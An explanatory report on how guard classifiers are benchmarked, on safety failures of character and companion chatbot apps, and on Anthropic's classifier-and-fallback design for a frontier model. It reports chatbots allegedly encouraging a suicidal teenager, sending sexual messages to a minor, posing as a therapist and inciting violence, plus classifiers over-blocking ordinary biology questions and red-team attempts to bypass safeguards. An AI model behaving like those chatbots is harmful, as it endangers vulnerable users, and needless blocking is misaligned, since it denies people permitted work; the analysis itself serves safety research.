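*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, using only requests chosen to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The best systems caught 93–96% of the harmful requests and flagged few harmless ones. Guard models did as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and were typically about five times as fast.

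Harsh and colleagues got much worse results. For a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they ran 14 downloadable guard models on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7% counted as unsafe. The table shows seven of the models. F1 is a common summary of accuracy that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The share of harmless text flagged is not in the paper's main results but follows from the other figures.

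| Guard model | Recall | Harmless text flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| Nemotron (8B) | 77% | 31% | 75% | 76% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74% | 33% | 73% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 69% | 25% | 77% | 73% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 12% | 82% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33% | 11% | 79% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 81% | 38% |

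Developers would not accept a filter that flags 46% of harmless text, but much of the text labelled harmless in this test is borderline. About 85% of the items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. Harsh and colleagues labelled these items using scores from Google's Perspective API, the comment classifier described in the previous section, and counted an item as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. More than three quarters of these items scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so about two thirds of the whole test is text that Perspective did not score as clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

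The results therefore depend heavily on the limit the researchers chose for counting an item as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's verdicts don't change with the limit, but its precision would be 97% at a limit of 0.3, where 91% of the items would count as unsafe, and 34% at a limit of 0.7, where 24% would.

The low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard needs the same caution. The model classified text using policies that the researchers supplied, so its recall depends partly on those policies. It caught more than 80% of the harmful requests in two smaller collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but only 20% of the RealToxicityPrompts items that Perspective scored as toxic. Much of what it "missed" in RealToxicityPrompts is probably rude or aggressive language. The developer of a story application whose characters swear and insult each other might prefer a guard model that lets such text through.

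### What a single number hides

Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall, arguing that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. A program that flagged every text would rank first, with a recall of 100%. Because more than half of the test items are unsafe, it would also have an F1 of 71%, higher than that of 8 of the 14 models.

Models with the same F1 score can also make quite different errors. Qwen3Guard and Nemotron both score 76% in the table, but Qwen3Guard flags about 50% more harmless texts than Nemotron and misses fewer harmful ones (16%, compared with 23%). A crisis helpline might therefore choose Qwen3Guard, while a publisher of crime fiction might prefer Nemotron.

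The same classifier can also get different F1 scores on different tests because F1 depends on the base rate. Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts from three collections:

| Collection | Prompts | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | A mixture of synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones |

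A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones in every collection would have an F1 of about 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest, only because harmful prompts are rarer in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis' headline score gives each collection equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts. The firm also separately reports recall and the share of safe text allowed, neither of which depends on how common harmful text is.

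### Labels that people dispute

A test can only measure how well a model agrees with the test's labels. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed some of GLiGuard's errors and found many where they thought the label was wrong or doubtful. One test set labelled "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe, and another labelled a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as unsafe. The researchers give no count, and they have an interest in blaming the labels for their own model's errors, but the labels in these examples are hard to defend.

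Other labels are correct only in context. One collection labels "Are you doing well today?" and "Yes, that is the one" as unsafe. The people who labelled them had read the whole conversation, but the test gives the classifier only these lines. A classifier could match these labels only by flagging ordinary remarks.

A few wrong labels can make a classifier's measured recall much too low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and that annotators mislabel 3% of the harmful texts and 3% of the harmless ones. They mark 3 harmful texts as safe and 27 harmless ones as harmful, so 124 texts are labeled "harmful". A perfect classifier flags the 100 texts that really are harmful, and 97 of those have the label. Its measured recall is 97 out of 124, or 78%, while its true recall is 100%.

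Some disagreements are about the policy, not the text. In the Microsoft study described in the first section, Hu and colleagues describe a neutral statement about the thumbscrew, an instrument of torture. The language model replied with a paragraph explaining how the device crushed fingers and who used it. Annotators rated the reply medium for violence because of the detail. An encyclopedia could print the same paragraph, and a history teacher would probably want the filter to pass it.

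*FlexGuard* (2026) argues that tests with one fixed label per item cannot show how well a classifier adapts to stricter or looser rules. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the designers of many tests made up their own categories of harm instead of taking them from established policies. Both problems affect fiction more than most text, because a bedtime story app and a horror magazine need different labels for the same scene.

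Researchers often remove disputed items from their tests. Yibo Hu left out the statements that human raters had placed in the middle of a five-point scale. *CircleGuardBench* (2025), a test from White Circle, which sells guard models, dropped every response on which three language models disagreed. Removing these items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than a real application, where the classifier must still judge doubtful text.

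### Tests that resemble the training data

Guard models tend to do well on data from their own makers. Zaratiana and colleagues report results for seven guard models. NVIDIA's NemoGuard came first on prompts from Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset, but second to last on HarmBench prompts. WildGuard tied for first on WildGuardTest, which was made by the same institute as the model, and came fifth on Aegis 2.0. A more extreme case is an early version of OpenAI's moderation system, whose F1 was 79% on OpenAI's own test data and 10% on HarmBench prompts, according to Wang and colleagues.

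A guard model can score well on familiar data without having seen the test items in training, because text from one source shares a style and its annotators follow the same definitions of harm. Classifiers and tests differ in the kinds of harmful text they target. OpenAI built its early system to detect categories such as hate and violence, while HarmBench consists largely of requests for help with harmful acts. A developer's own text will differ in style, and the developer will define harm differently, so a score on familiar data is likely to overstate the model's accuracy on that text.

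Hu reports results separately for test sets that overlap with a guard model's training data, but most comparisons do not. For example, Artificial Analysis' comparison includes WildGuard and takes a third of its headline score from WildGuardTest.

### Judging responses instead of prompts

An output classifier has to judge what the language model wrote, but two of the largest comparisons tested only prompts. Harsh and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. Artificial Analysis left the space for a response empty, even in templates that have one. Their rankings may not carry over to responses, as the average F1 scores that Zaratiana and colleagues report suggest:

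| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 89.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| GLiGuard (0.3B) | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 84.6% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 69.6% | 66.5% |

PolyGuard is the best of the seven on prompts but the second worst on responses, so a developer who used the prompt scores to choose an output classifier would have chosen poorly.

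All seven models score lower on responses than on prompts, but the two columns use different collections, so the lower scores alone do not prove that responses are harder to judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which included ToxicChat among the prompts, WildGuard scored about 78% on both prompts and responses.

The Microsoft study offers a better comparison because the same models graded both prompts and responses, using the same four categories. These were general-purpose models with written instructions, not guard models. GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.87 on prompts to 0.31 on responses, partly because harmful content was rarer in the responses. Annotators marked 17% of the labels for prompts as harmful but only 3% of those for responses. Even if GPT-5 had judged responses as well as it judged prompts, this difference would have reduced its F1 to about 0.56.

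The rest of the fall comes mostly from recall, which dropped from 92% to 48%. GPT-5 flagged only slightly more of the text labelled harmless, about 5% compared with 4%. Most of the harmful responses were at the lowest level of severity, so many of the misses were probably mild. Length may also have contributed. The typical prompt was 21 tokens long and the typical response 221, which leaves more room for one harmful sentence among harmless ones. Adding examples of graded responses to the instructions did not help much.

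Waibl and colleagues built a separate test for output classifiers, with 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless request-response pairs. They generated all the responses with a language model that rarely refuses, then had another model rewrite them so that classifiers could not recognise the first model's style. The researchers checked all of the harmless pairs by hand but only 200 of the harmful ones. Because the harmful responses in this test follow harmful requests, a guard model that reads both could do well by judging the request alone. HaloGuard's developers found this fault in their own model. A harder test would include many harmless responses to harmful requests, like those most real assistants produce.

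### Fiction is missing from the results

None of these comparisons reports how often guard models err on fiction. CircleGuardBench comes closest, because one of its 17 categories covers creative writing and roleplay about crime, unethical behaviour or "underground themes". But White Circle publishes no separate accuracy figure for that category. The benchmark also lists the category as harmful content, alongside drug production and financial fraud. A guard model could therefore lose points for passing an ordinary heist story, even though a publisher would want it to pass.

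The available evidence is mainly examples of individual errors. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard flags some harmless sentences because they contain alarming words, such as "charge" in a question about charging people for a newsletter. It also misses some harmful requests wrapped in a long story or a roleplay. An application that handles a lot of fiction could therefore have both false positives and false negatives. The researchers do not say how common either error is, and all their examples are prompts.

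None of these tests scores the same passage with and without the story around it. SEA-SafeguardBench compared verdicts on responses with and without the user's prompt, but a prompt provides much less context than the earlier chapters of a novel.

A developer could build such a test from pairs of passages that use the same words, once as dialogue in a story and once as a message to a real person, with enough surrounding text to tell which is which. If the correct verdict is "safe" for the first and "unsafe" for the second, a guard model that ignores the context gets exactly one of the two right, whatever its threshold. Its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Counting only the pairs in which both verdicts are right would show the failure more clearly, because the model would score zero.

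The test would need a second set of texts that should be flagged whether or not they are framed as fiction, such as working weapon instructions given once by a character and once by an assistant. Otherwise a guard model could get a perfect score by passing everything that looks like a story.

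## Character and companion apps: judging text inside a fiction

On character apps, people chat with an AI that plays a part, such as a detective, a vampire or a jealous boyfriend. Other users write most of the characters. Companion apps are similar but usually give each user one lasting friend or partner. Almost everything on these apps is roleplay, so a classifier that doesn't account for the fiction will both flag harmless text and miss harmful text.

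A kidnapper in a detective roleplay might make a threat, and a classifier may flag it although nobody is in danger. In another chat, a character playing the user's girlfriend says, "I miss you. Come home soon." A classifier that reads only this line will pass it. But if the user has written earlier that he could be with her by dying, the line encourages him to kill himself. No threshold can correct both mistakes, because the harmful line gets a lower score than the harmless threat.

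### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026, reports the largest test of character apps so far. Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI, which has more than 100 million visits a month. The questions came from an existing safety test and covered 16 categories, such as fraud, adult content and dangerous information.

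On each platform, the researchers divided the questions among 100 popular characters, 50 to each, and then did the same with 100 randomly chosen characters. They started a new chat for every question and asked it twice in a row, because some characters open with a fixed speech and some apps cut long answers short. They then joined the two answers.

A guard model called MD-Judge then read each question with its answer and rated the answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as unsafe. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7%. The platforms ranged from about 80% for Joyland to just under 39% for LoveScape, and Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about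 it.

Characters on the same platform also differed. The table shows how far some groups were from the average for their platform.

| Kind of character | Difference in unsafe answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Villains and members of criminal groups | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| The user's enemy | +8 |
| The user's friend | −4 |
| Children | −10 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

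Popular characters gave unsafe responses more often than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on 8 of those. A company that made its characters safer might therefore lose users.

### What the judge could not see

Wei and colleagues do not want platforms to remove everything their test counts as unsafe. They write that such content is not always bad in literary fiction, and that "A world of only 'good' or inoffensive characters would lack depth."

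MD-Judge couldn't take that into account because its input included the question and the answer, but not the character's description or the chat's opening scene. If a cruel queen and a homework helper insult the user in the same words, MD-Judge has no basis for rating them differently, even though the user chose the queen for her cruelty.

A fictional speaker does little to excuse text that poses security threats or helps with illegal activities, and the platforms' unsafe rates were among the highest in those two categories, with medians around 80%. Most of the gap between the platforms and ordinary models is therefore probably real. But characters also used toxic language more often than ordinary models did when the question was about something else, and some of that may come from villains staying in role.

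The questions were also direct requests for harmful content rather than turns in a story. The 65.1% therefore measures how readily characters comply with such requests, not the share of ordinary roleplay that is harmful.

To check MD-Judge, the researchers labelled 500 of the answers themselves. They report its accuracy (85.2%), precision (85.3%) and recall (88.4%), which together imply these counts:

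| | MD-Judge: unsafe | MD-Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: unsafe | 244 | 32 |
| Researchers: safe | 42 | 182 |

MD-Judge flagged 286 answers as unsafe and the researchers flagged 276, so its two kinds of error nearly cancel out and hardly change the overall unsafe rate. It would do much worse as a filter, because it flagged 42 of the 224 harmless answers (19%). Qwen3Guard missed only 14 unsafe answers but flagged 58 harmless ones (26%).

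MD-Judge probably wrongly flags harmless answers more often when they come from characters than when they come from ordinary assistants. If it had wrongly flagged 19% of the assistants' harmless answers, it would have flagged at least 19% of all their answers, but it flagged only 17.7%. The sample is too small to be sure of this, and it can't show how many labels would change if the labellers read the whole story.

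### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the app, along with its two founders and Google.

According to the lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*, the teen promised one of the characters that he would come home to her, and the chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?", the chatbot answered, "Please do, my sweet king," and he died moments later.

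None of those words would appear on a list of dangerous terms, and a classifier that read only the last reply would have had no basis for flagging it, since a fictional lover might say the same in any romance. The alleged meaning of "home," a place Sewell would reach by dying, comes from the earlier conversation. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, says that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the app failed to activate meaningful safeguards and kept steering the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting" dimensions.

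The lawsuit also describes messages that a classifier could have caught without seeing the rest of the conversation. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, says that chatbots sent her son sexually explicit messages and that one falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also says the platform had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. If this is right, the app had many chances to intervene before the last exchange.

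No court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. In May 2025 the judge granted part of the company's motion to dismiss and denied the rest. Garcia told the Senate that the court had so far rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's messages as speech. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, as a court filing of January 7, 2026 shows, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

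### Harm that builds up over many turns

An app that uses earlier messages can judge an affectionate line from a character much better, though still not well. As an invented example, suppose a romantic character says something like "come home to me" in a million chats, and the user is at risk of suicide in 100 of them. A classifier that reads only that line can do no better than give it a score of 0.0001 in every chat, which is the share of those chats where the user is at risk.

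Now suppose that 80 of the 100 users at risk had mentioned suicide earlier in the chat, and so had 4,000 of the others, mostly because somebody in their story was suicidal. Of the 4,080 chats with an earlier mention, 80 involve a user at risk, or about 2%. Taking the earlier mention into account therefore makes the score about 200 times higher. An app that ended every such story would still be wrong 49 times out of 50. But an app could reasonably have the character avoid the line and offer the user help outside the story, because a false positive would then do little harm.

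In other chats, no single message is alarming. A developer could keep a running total by adding each new message's score to nine tenths of the previous total. If every message scores 0.1, the total passes 0.8 at the sixteenth message, although no message comes near a threshold of 0.5. But a war story with a little violence on every page would reach the same total. A running total therefore suits topics where repetition is itself a warning sign, such as the user's own death.

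The test by Wei and colleagues could not detect harm of this kind, because each question started a new chat.

### The context a correct judgment needs

A person judging these chats would want to know more than what the last message says. The table lists six things they might ask about and what it would take to give a classifier each answer.

| Context | Can a classifier have it? | Cost in privacy | Cost in delay |
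|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | Yes | High, especially if another company runs the classifier | Grows with the length of the chat |
| The user's age | Approximately | An identity check, or inference from behaviour | Little after the first check |
| The user's state of mind | Only as an estimate | High, because it is health information | Small |
| Whether real people are named | Public figures, yes; private people, rarely | Low for public figures | Small |
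| Whether instructions would work outside the story | Often, from the text alone | None | May need a larger, slower model |
| Whether the user still treats it as a story | Only from indirect signs | High | An interruption, if the app asks |

Rereading a long chat at every turn takes a lot of computation. In a chat of 200 messages with 100 tokens each, a classifier that starts from the beginning every time reads about 2 million tokens, compared with 20,000 if it reads each message once. It can avoid much of this work by storing intermediate results, or by reading a summary and the latest few messages. But a summary might leave out the sentence that explains what "home" means.

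Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing in October 2026 showed the privacy risk of storing users' chats. The company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It planned to auction the chats, including those from 2.1 million minors' accounts, on December 1. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The attorneys general of 42 states and territories tried to stop the sale, saying the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

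A classifier needs access to the earlier messages, but the company doesn't have to keep them for years. An app could delete old chats and keep only a note that the user mentioned suicide. The note would also be sensitive, but it would reveal far less than the transcript.

Age is easier to pass on, since the only input the classifier needs is whether the user is a minor, but finding that out is harder. Character.AI announced that it would combine its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. One clue it used was the type of character a person chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Such a model could presumably misclassify adults who like cartoon characters as children.

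Even a fairly accurate age check makes many mistakes on a large app. Character.AI had about 20 million users in 2025, and about 10% of them were minors. An age model that recognised 90% of the minors and mistook 5% of the adults for minors would miss 200,000 minors and wrongly restrict 900,000 adults, a third of everyone it restricted.

Companies already act on estimates of a user's state of mind. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models better suited to handle them. Detecting distress is harder in roleplay, because "I can't go on" may be a line the user wrote for a wounded soldier.

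The text may not show whether a name belongs to a real person. According to Internet Matters, an October 2024 investigation found Character.AI chatbots that imitated Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell, two British teenagers who had died. A classifier could check for such names on a list of people in the news, but the list wouldn't show whether "Sarah" is a character or the user's former wife. Violent talk is also more serious when the target is real. In a test with accounts for 13-year-olds, Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, including against public figures, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

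Harmful instructions are the easiest content to judge. When a villain boasts that he poisoned the duke, the classifier only has to check whether he gives enough detail for a reader to do the same.

What the user believes is the hardest thing to judge. Possible signs include mentioning the character in connection with real plans, asking whether the character is waiting somewhere, or giving up friends for it. None is conclusive, since a committed roleplayer might write any of them in character. The app can ask the user directly, outside the story, but asking often would ruin the fiction. A banner stating that everything is invented does not help the classifier, because it describes the text and not the user's beliefs.

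### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI announced its first new measures in October 2024, as Garcia's lawsuit became public. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, they included a suicide-prevention pop-up triggered by certain phrases, a notice after an hour of use and clearer disclaimers. The pop-up could respond to an explicit mention of suicide but not to "come home".

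In December 2024, after a second lawsuit, Character.AI announced a separate language model for teenagers. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company said it aimed to guide the model away from "sensitive or suggestive content". Candid.Technology reports that the company also strengthened the classifiers that screen its models' outputs.

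According to Character.AI's guidelines, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the model for minors has "additional and more conservative classifiers" and teenagers can use only a narrower set of characters. In terms of the loss formula in the first section, the company treats a miss as worse when the reader is a minor, and accepts more false positives as a result.

These measures had gaps. *Social AI Companions*, by Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media for families, reports that its testers could easily reach sexual content on companion apps, even with Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers on.

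On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first and then less (Fortune, 2025). The company explained that regulators and others had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Character.AI was no longer relying on better filtering to address that concern.

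Character.AI replaced chat for minors with Stories, in which they pick the characters and choose how the plot develops, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Choosing a plot leaves less room than months of free conversation for a word to take on a private meaning, as "home" did. But the advocacy group ParentsTogether found stories in which cartoon characters acted out disturbing scenarios. It also pointed out that Character.AI did not verify age on new adult accounts, so a child could open one.

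### What four companion apps checked

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI and three other companies to describe their safeguards between July and September 2025. The table summarises the answers in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety did not test whether the answers were true.

| App | Checks on what users write | Checks on what the AI writes |
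|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | On all models | Classifiers on all relevant models |
| Chai | On some models | On the models it hosts itself |
| Chub AI | A blocklist for child sexual abuse material, on 56% of models | None |
| Nomi | On some models | On some models |

None of the companies gave eSafety a numerical error rate for its tools. Chub AI had none. Nomi had stopped recording some of its rates and did not know others. Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, but its methods did not produce a single error rate.

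Character.AI also confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography and 642 of self-harm material in those three months, even though it checked all its models. The counts include only what users noticed and reported, and some of the reports may be about images or characters' profiles instead of chat.

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text expresses positive or negative feelings. None of the four companies used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and instead classifies what the user is trying to achieve in the conversation. It has a point, because a tragedy is full of negative feeling and Sewell's last exchange was affectionate. Sentiment would have been misleading in both cases. But classifying the user's aim requires much the same context, and Chai did not show how often it gets the aim right.

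For adults, Character.AI used a list of suicide and self-harm terms to decide when to direct a user to support. For minors, it added a classifier that checked the model's outputs. An adult at risk who avoided the listed words was therefore more likely than a minor to get no offer of help. Character.AI told eSafety that it was developing a way to detect negative emotional cues.

### The dispute over filtering fiction

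Writers and adult users have a strong case against broad filters. Stories need characters who threaten, lie and hurt each other, and AI Dungeon's players were angry when a crude filter interrupted them in 2021. The results from the 16 platforms suggest that a filter strict enough to make villains answer like friends would make the villains useless while barely changing the friends.

Adults can also choose what they read, and some benefit from it. Internet Matters notes that some users credit Character.AI with supporting their mental health. Even Common Sense Media, a critic of the app, sees promise in some uses, such as offering what feels like support without judgment. But it warns against assuming that the app relieves loneliness.

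Child-safety advocates reply that these benefits do not justify the risk to children, and Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use Character.AI. Their concerns go beyond individual passages. Garcia told the Senate that the company designed its chatbots to exploit teenagers' emotions and keep them online as long as possible. A filter that removed every explicit sentence would leave that kind of exploitative relationship intact, and it would also let through her son's final exchange with the chatbot.

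The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest, because they are mostly talking about different users. Garcia asked Congress to stop chatbots from engaging children with "romantic or sensual" outputs and to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. She did not ask for an end to dark fiction for adults. A platform that knew each user's age could apply strict limits to minors and still allow adults dark fiction. Much of the remaining dispute is about how many adults should have to prove their age and what happens to the proof they provide. *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company's plans for checking ages drew questions as soon as it announced its ban.

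But age limits don't protect a suicidal adult. For adults, a stricter filter on violence or sex would mostly catch fiction. Detecting signs of distress in the user would be more useful, because the app can then offer help without changing what villains may say. Instructions that would work in real life and threats against real people need a limit whatever the user's age.

### What regulators have required

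Australia's rules go the furthest of those discussed here. The country's remaining codes on age-restricted material took effect on March 9, 2026 and cover companion apps. Services must check users' ages before giving access to the features most likely to produce pornography or self-harm material. Medium-risk services without age checks must have extra protections for children. Companies must also test their systems regularly and document the results. A breach can cost up to A$49.5 million.

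Regulatory pressure has already changed which companion apps Australians can use and how they get access. Chub AI withdrew from the country on October 1, 2025, while eSafety was engaging with companion app providers about protecting children. Chai has since stopped offering free access, and Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026. Withdrawing an app protects children from it but also takes it away from adults who used it for fiction.

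California passed a chatbot law in October 2025, but Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was the company's own decision. OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should treat teenagers, set out in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), are also company policy.

A company or its buyer can reverse such decisions. On October 14, 2026, two days after Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general raised this problem with the court and asked that any sale of the business address child safety and privacy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the limits for minors as incomplete and voluntary, and says a future buyer could undo them.

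## Claude Fable: passing flagged requests to a less capable model

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was more capable than any model Anthropic had offered to the public, and on a few subjects a good answer could help someone attack computer systems or develop a biological weapon. Anthropic added classifiers for those subjects. If one of them flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user sees a notice.

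In 2021, Latitude used a fallback to keep stories going when OpenAI's filter flagged them. Anthropic built both models and the classifiers, so no third party scores the text.

According to Anthropic, the classifiers at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). None covers violent or sexual writing. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5.

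### One request, from the first check to the fallback

Suppose a programmer asks Fable why a program crashes when it opens a file with a very long name. This is an ordinary question, but attackers can sometimes exploit such a crash, so a cybersecurity classifier might flag the request.

The first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers Fable computes internally as it processes text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a separate language model. The results from both classifiers determine whether the conversation is blocked. If the question is blocked before Fable has written anything, the Claude app sends it to Opus 4.8. A notice tells the programmer that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

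The classifiers also check what Fable writes, so a block can come partway through an answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that in applications that use Anthropic's automatic fallback, the text that has already appeared stays and Opus continues from where Fable stopped. The programmer gets a complete answer, but the block doesn't remove anything Fable had already revealed.

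*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, states that a flagged prompt never reached Fable. That can't be true of every flagged request, because Anthropic's guide describes Fable's answers being blocked partway through.

The checks cover everything Fable reads, including earlier messages, attached files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A file can therefore trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus. If the programmer switches back to Fable, the original question is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying.

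Users can turn off automatic switching. With it off, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Other companies that build applications on Fable have to request the fallback each time they call the model, or flagged requests are refused. They also have to tell their users about the fallback. If the block comes before any text has appeared, an application that shows text as it is generated receives Opus's answer with no marker at the start, and the developer has to check the usage record to find out which model wrote it. Anthropic's own apps announce every switch, but other companies' applications might not.

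For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic now sends flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, but still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning no longer go to a fallback model.

### Why the classifier reads the question with the answer

Fable's cybersecurity checks follow a design that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from these.

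The 2025 version had two classifiers, one that read only the prompt and one that read only the response. After each token, the response classifier estimated whether the full response would be harmful, so that the system could stop the text early. Together, the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

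Neither of those classifiers assessed a question and its answer together, so "Yes, that should work" got the same score whether the question was about a cake or a bomb. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried a single classifier that checks the response as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account. When testers tried to get past the safeguards, serious failures were less than half as frequent as with the two earlier classifiers.

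This classifier took 50% more compute to run than the 2025 pair, because a larger model now had to process every response. The researchers reduced the compute by screening the traffic first with a lighter check, which in the final version is a probe. The probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word is less likely to cause a flag.

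If the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the probe gives a raw score of 2, or an 88% chance of harm, and the second-stage classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or 44%, which is half the probe's estimate. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, but the system flagged only 0.05% of all requests. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the requests it received.

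The table shows the designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared.

| Design | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers (2025) | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

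The last design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. It refuses slightly more requests than the two designs above it, but it is far cheaper and did best when testers tried to get past it.

Anthropic's two papers give different refusal rates for the 2025 design. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 design to 0.05% with the new one. The drop is only about 32% if the 2025 rate is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report. All these rates come from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable's classifiers cover much more, so it passes requests to the less capable model much more often.

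### Giraffes and other harmless requests

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that about one request in 400 was flagged. The figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false positive rate.

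Results differ widely between subjects, which the average does not show. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from around the launch, gave Fable 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
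| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

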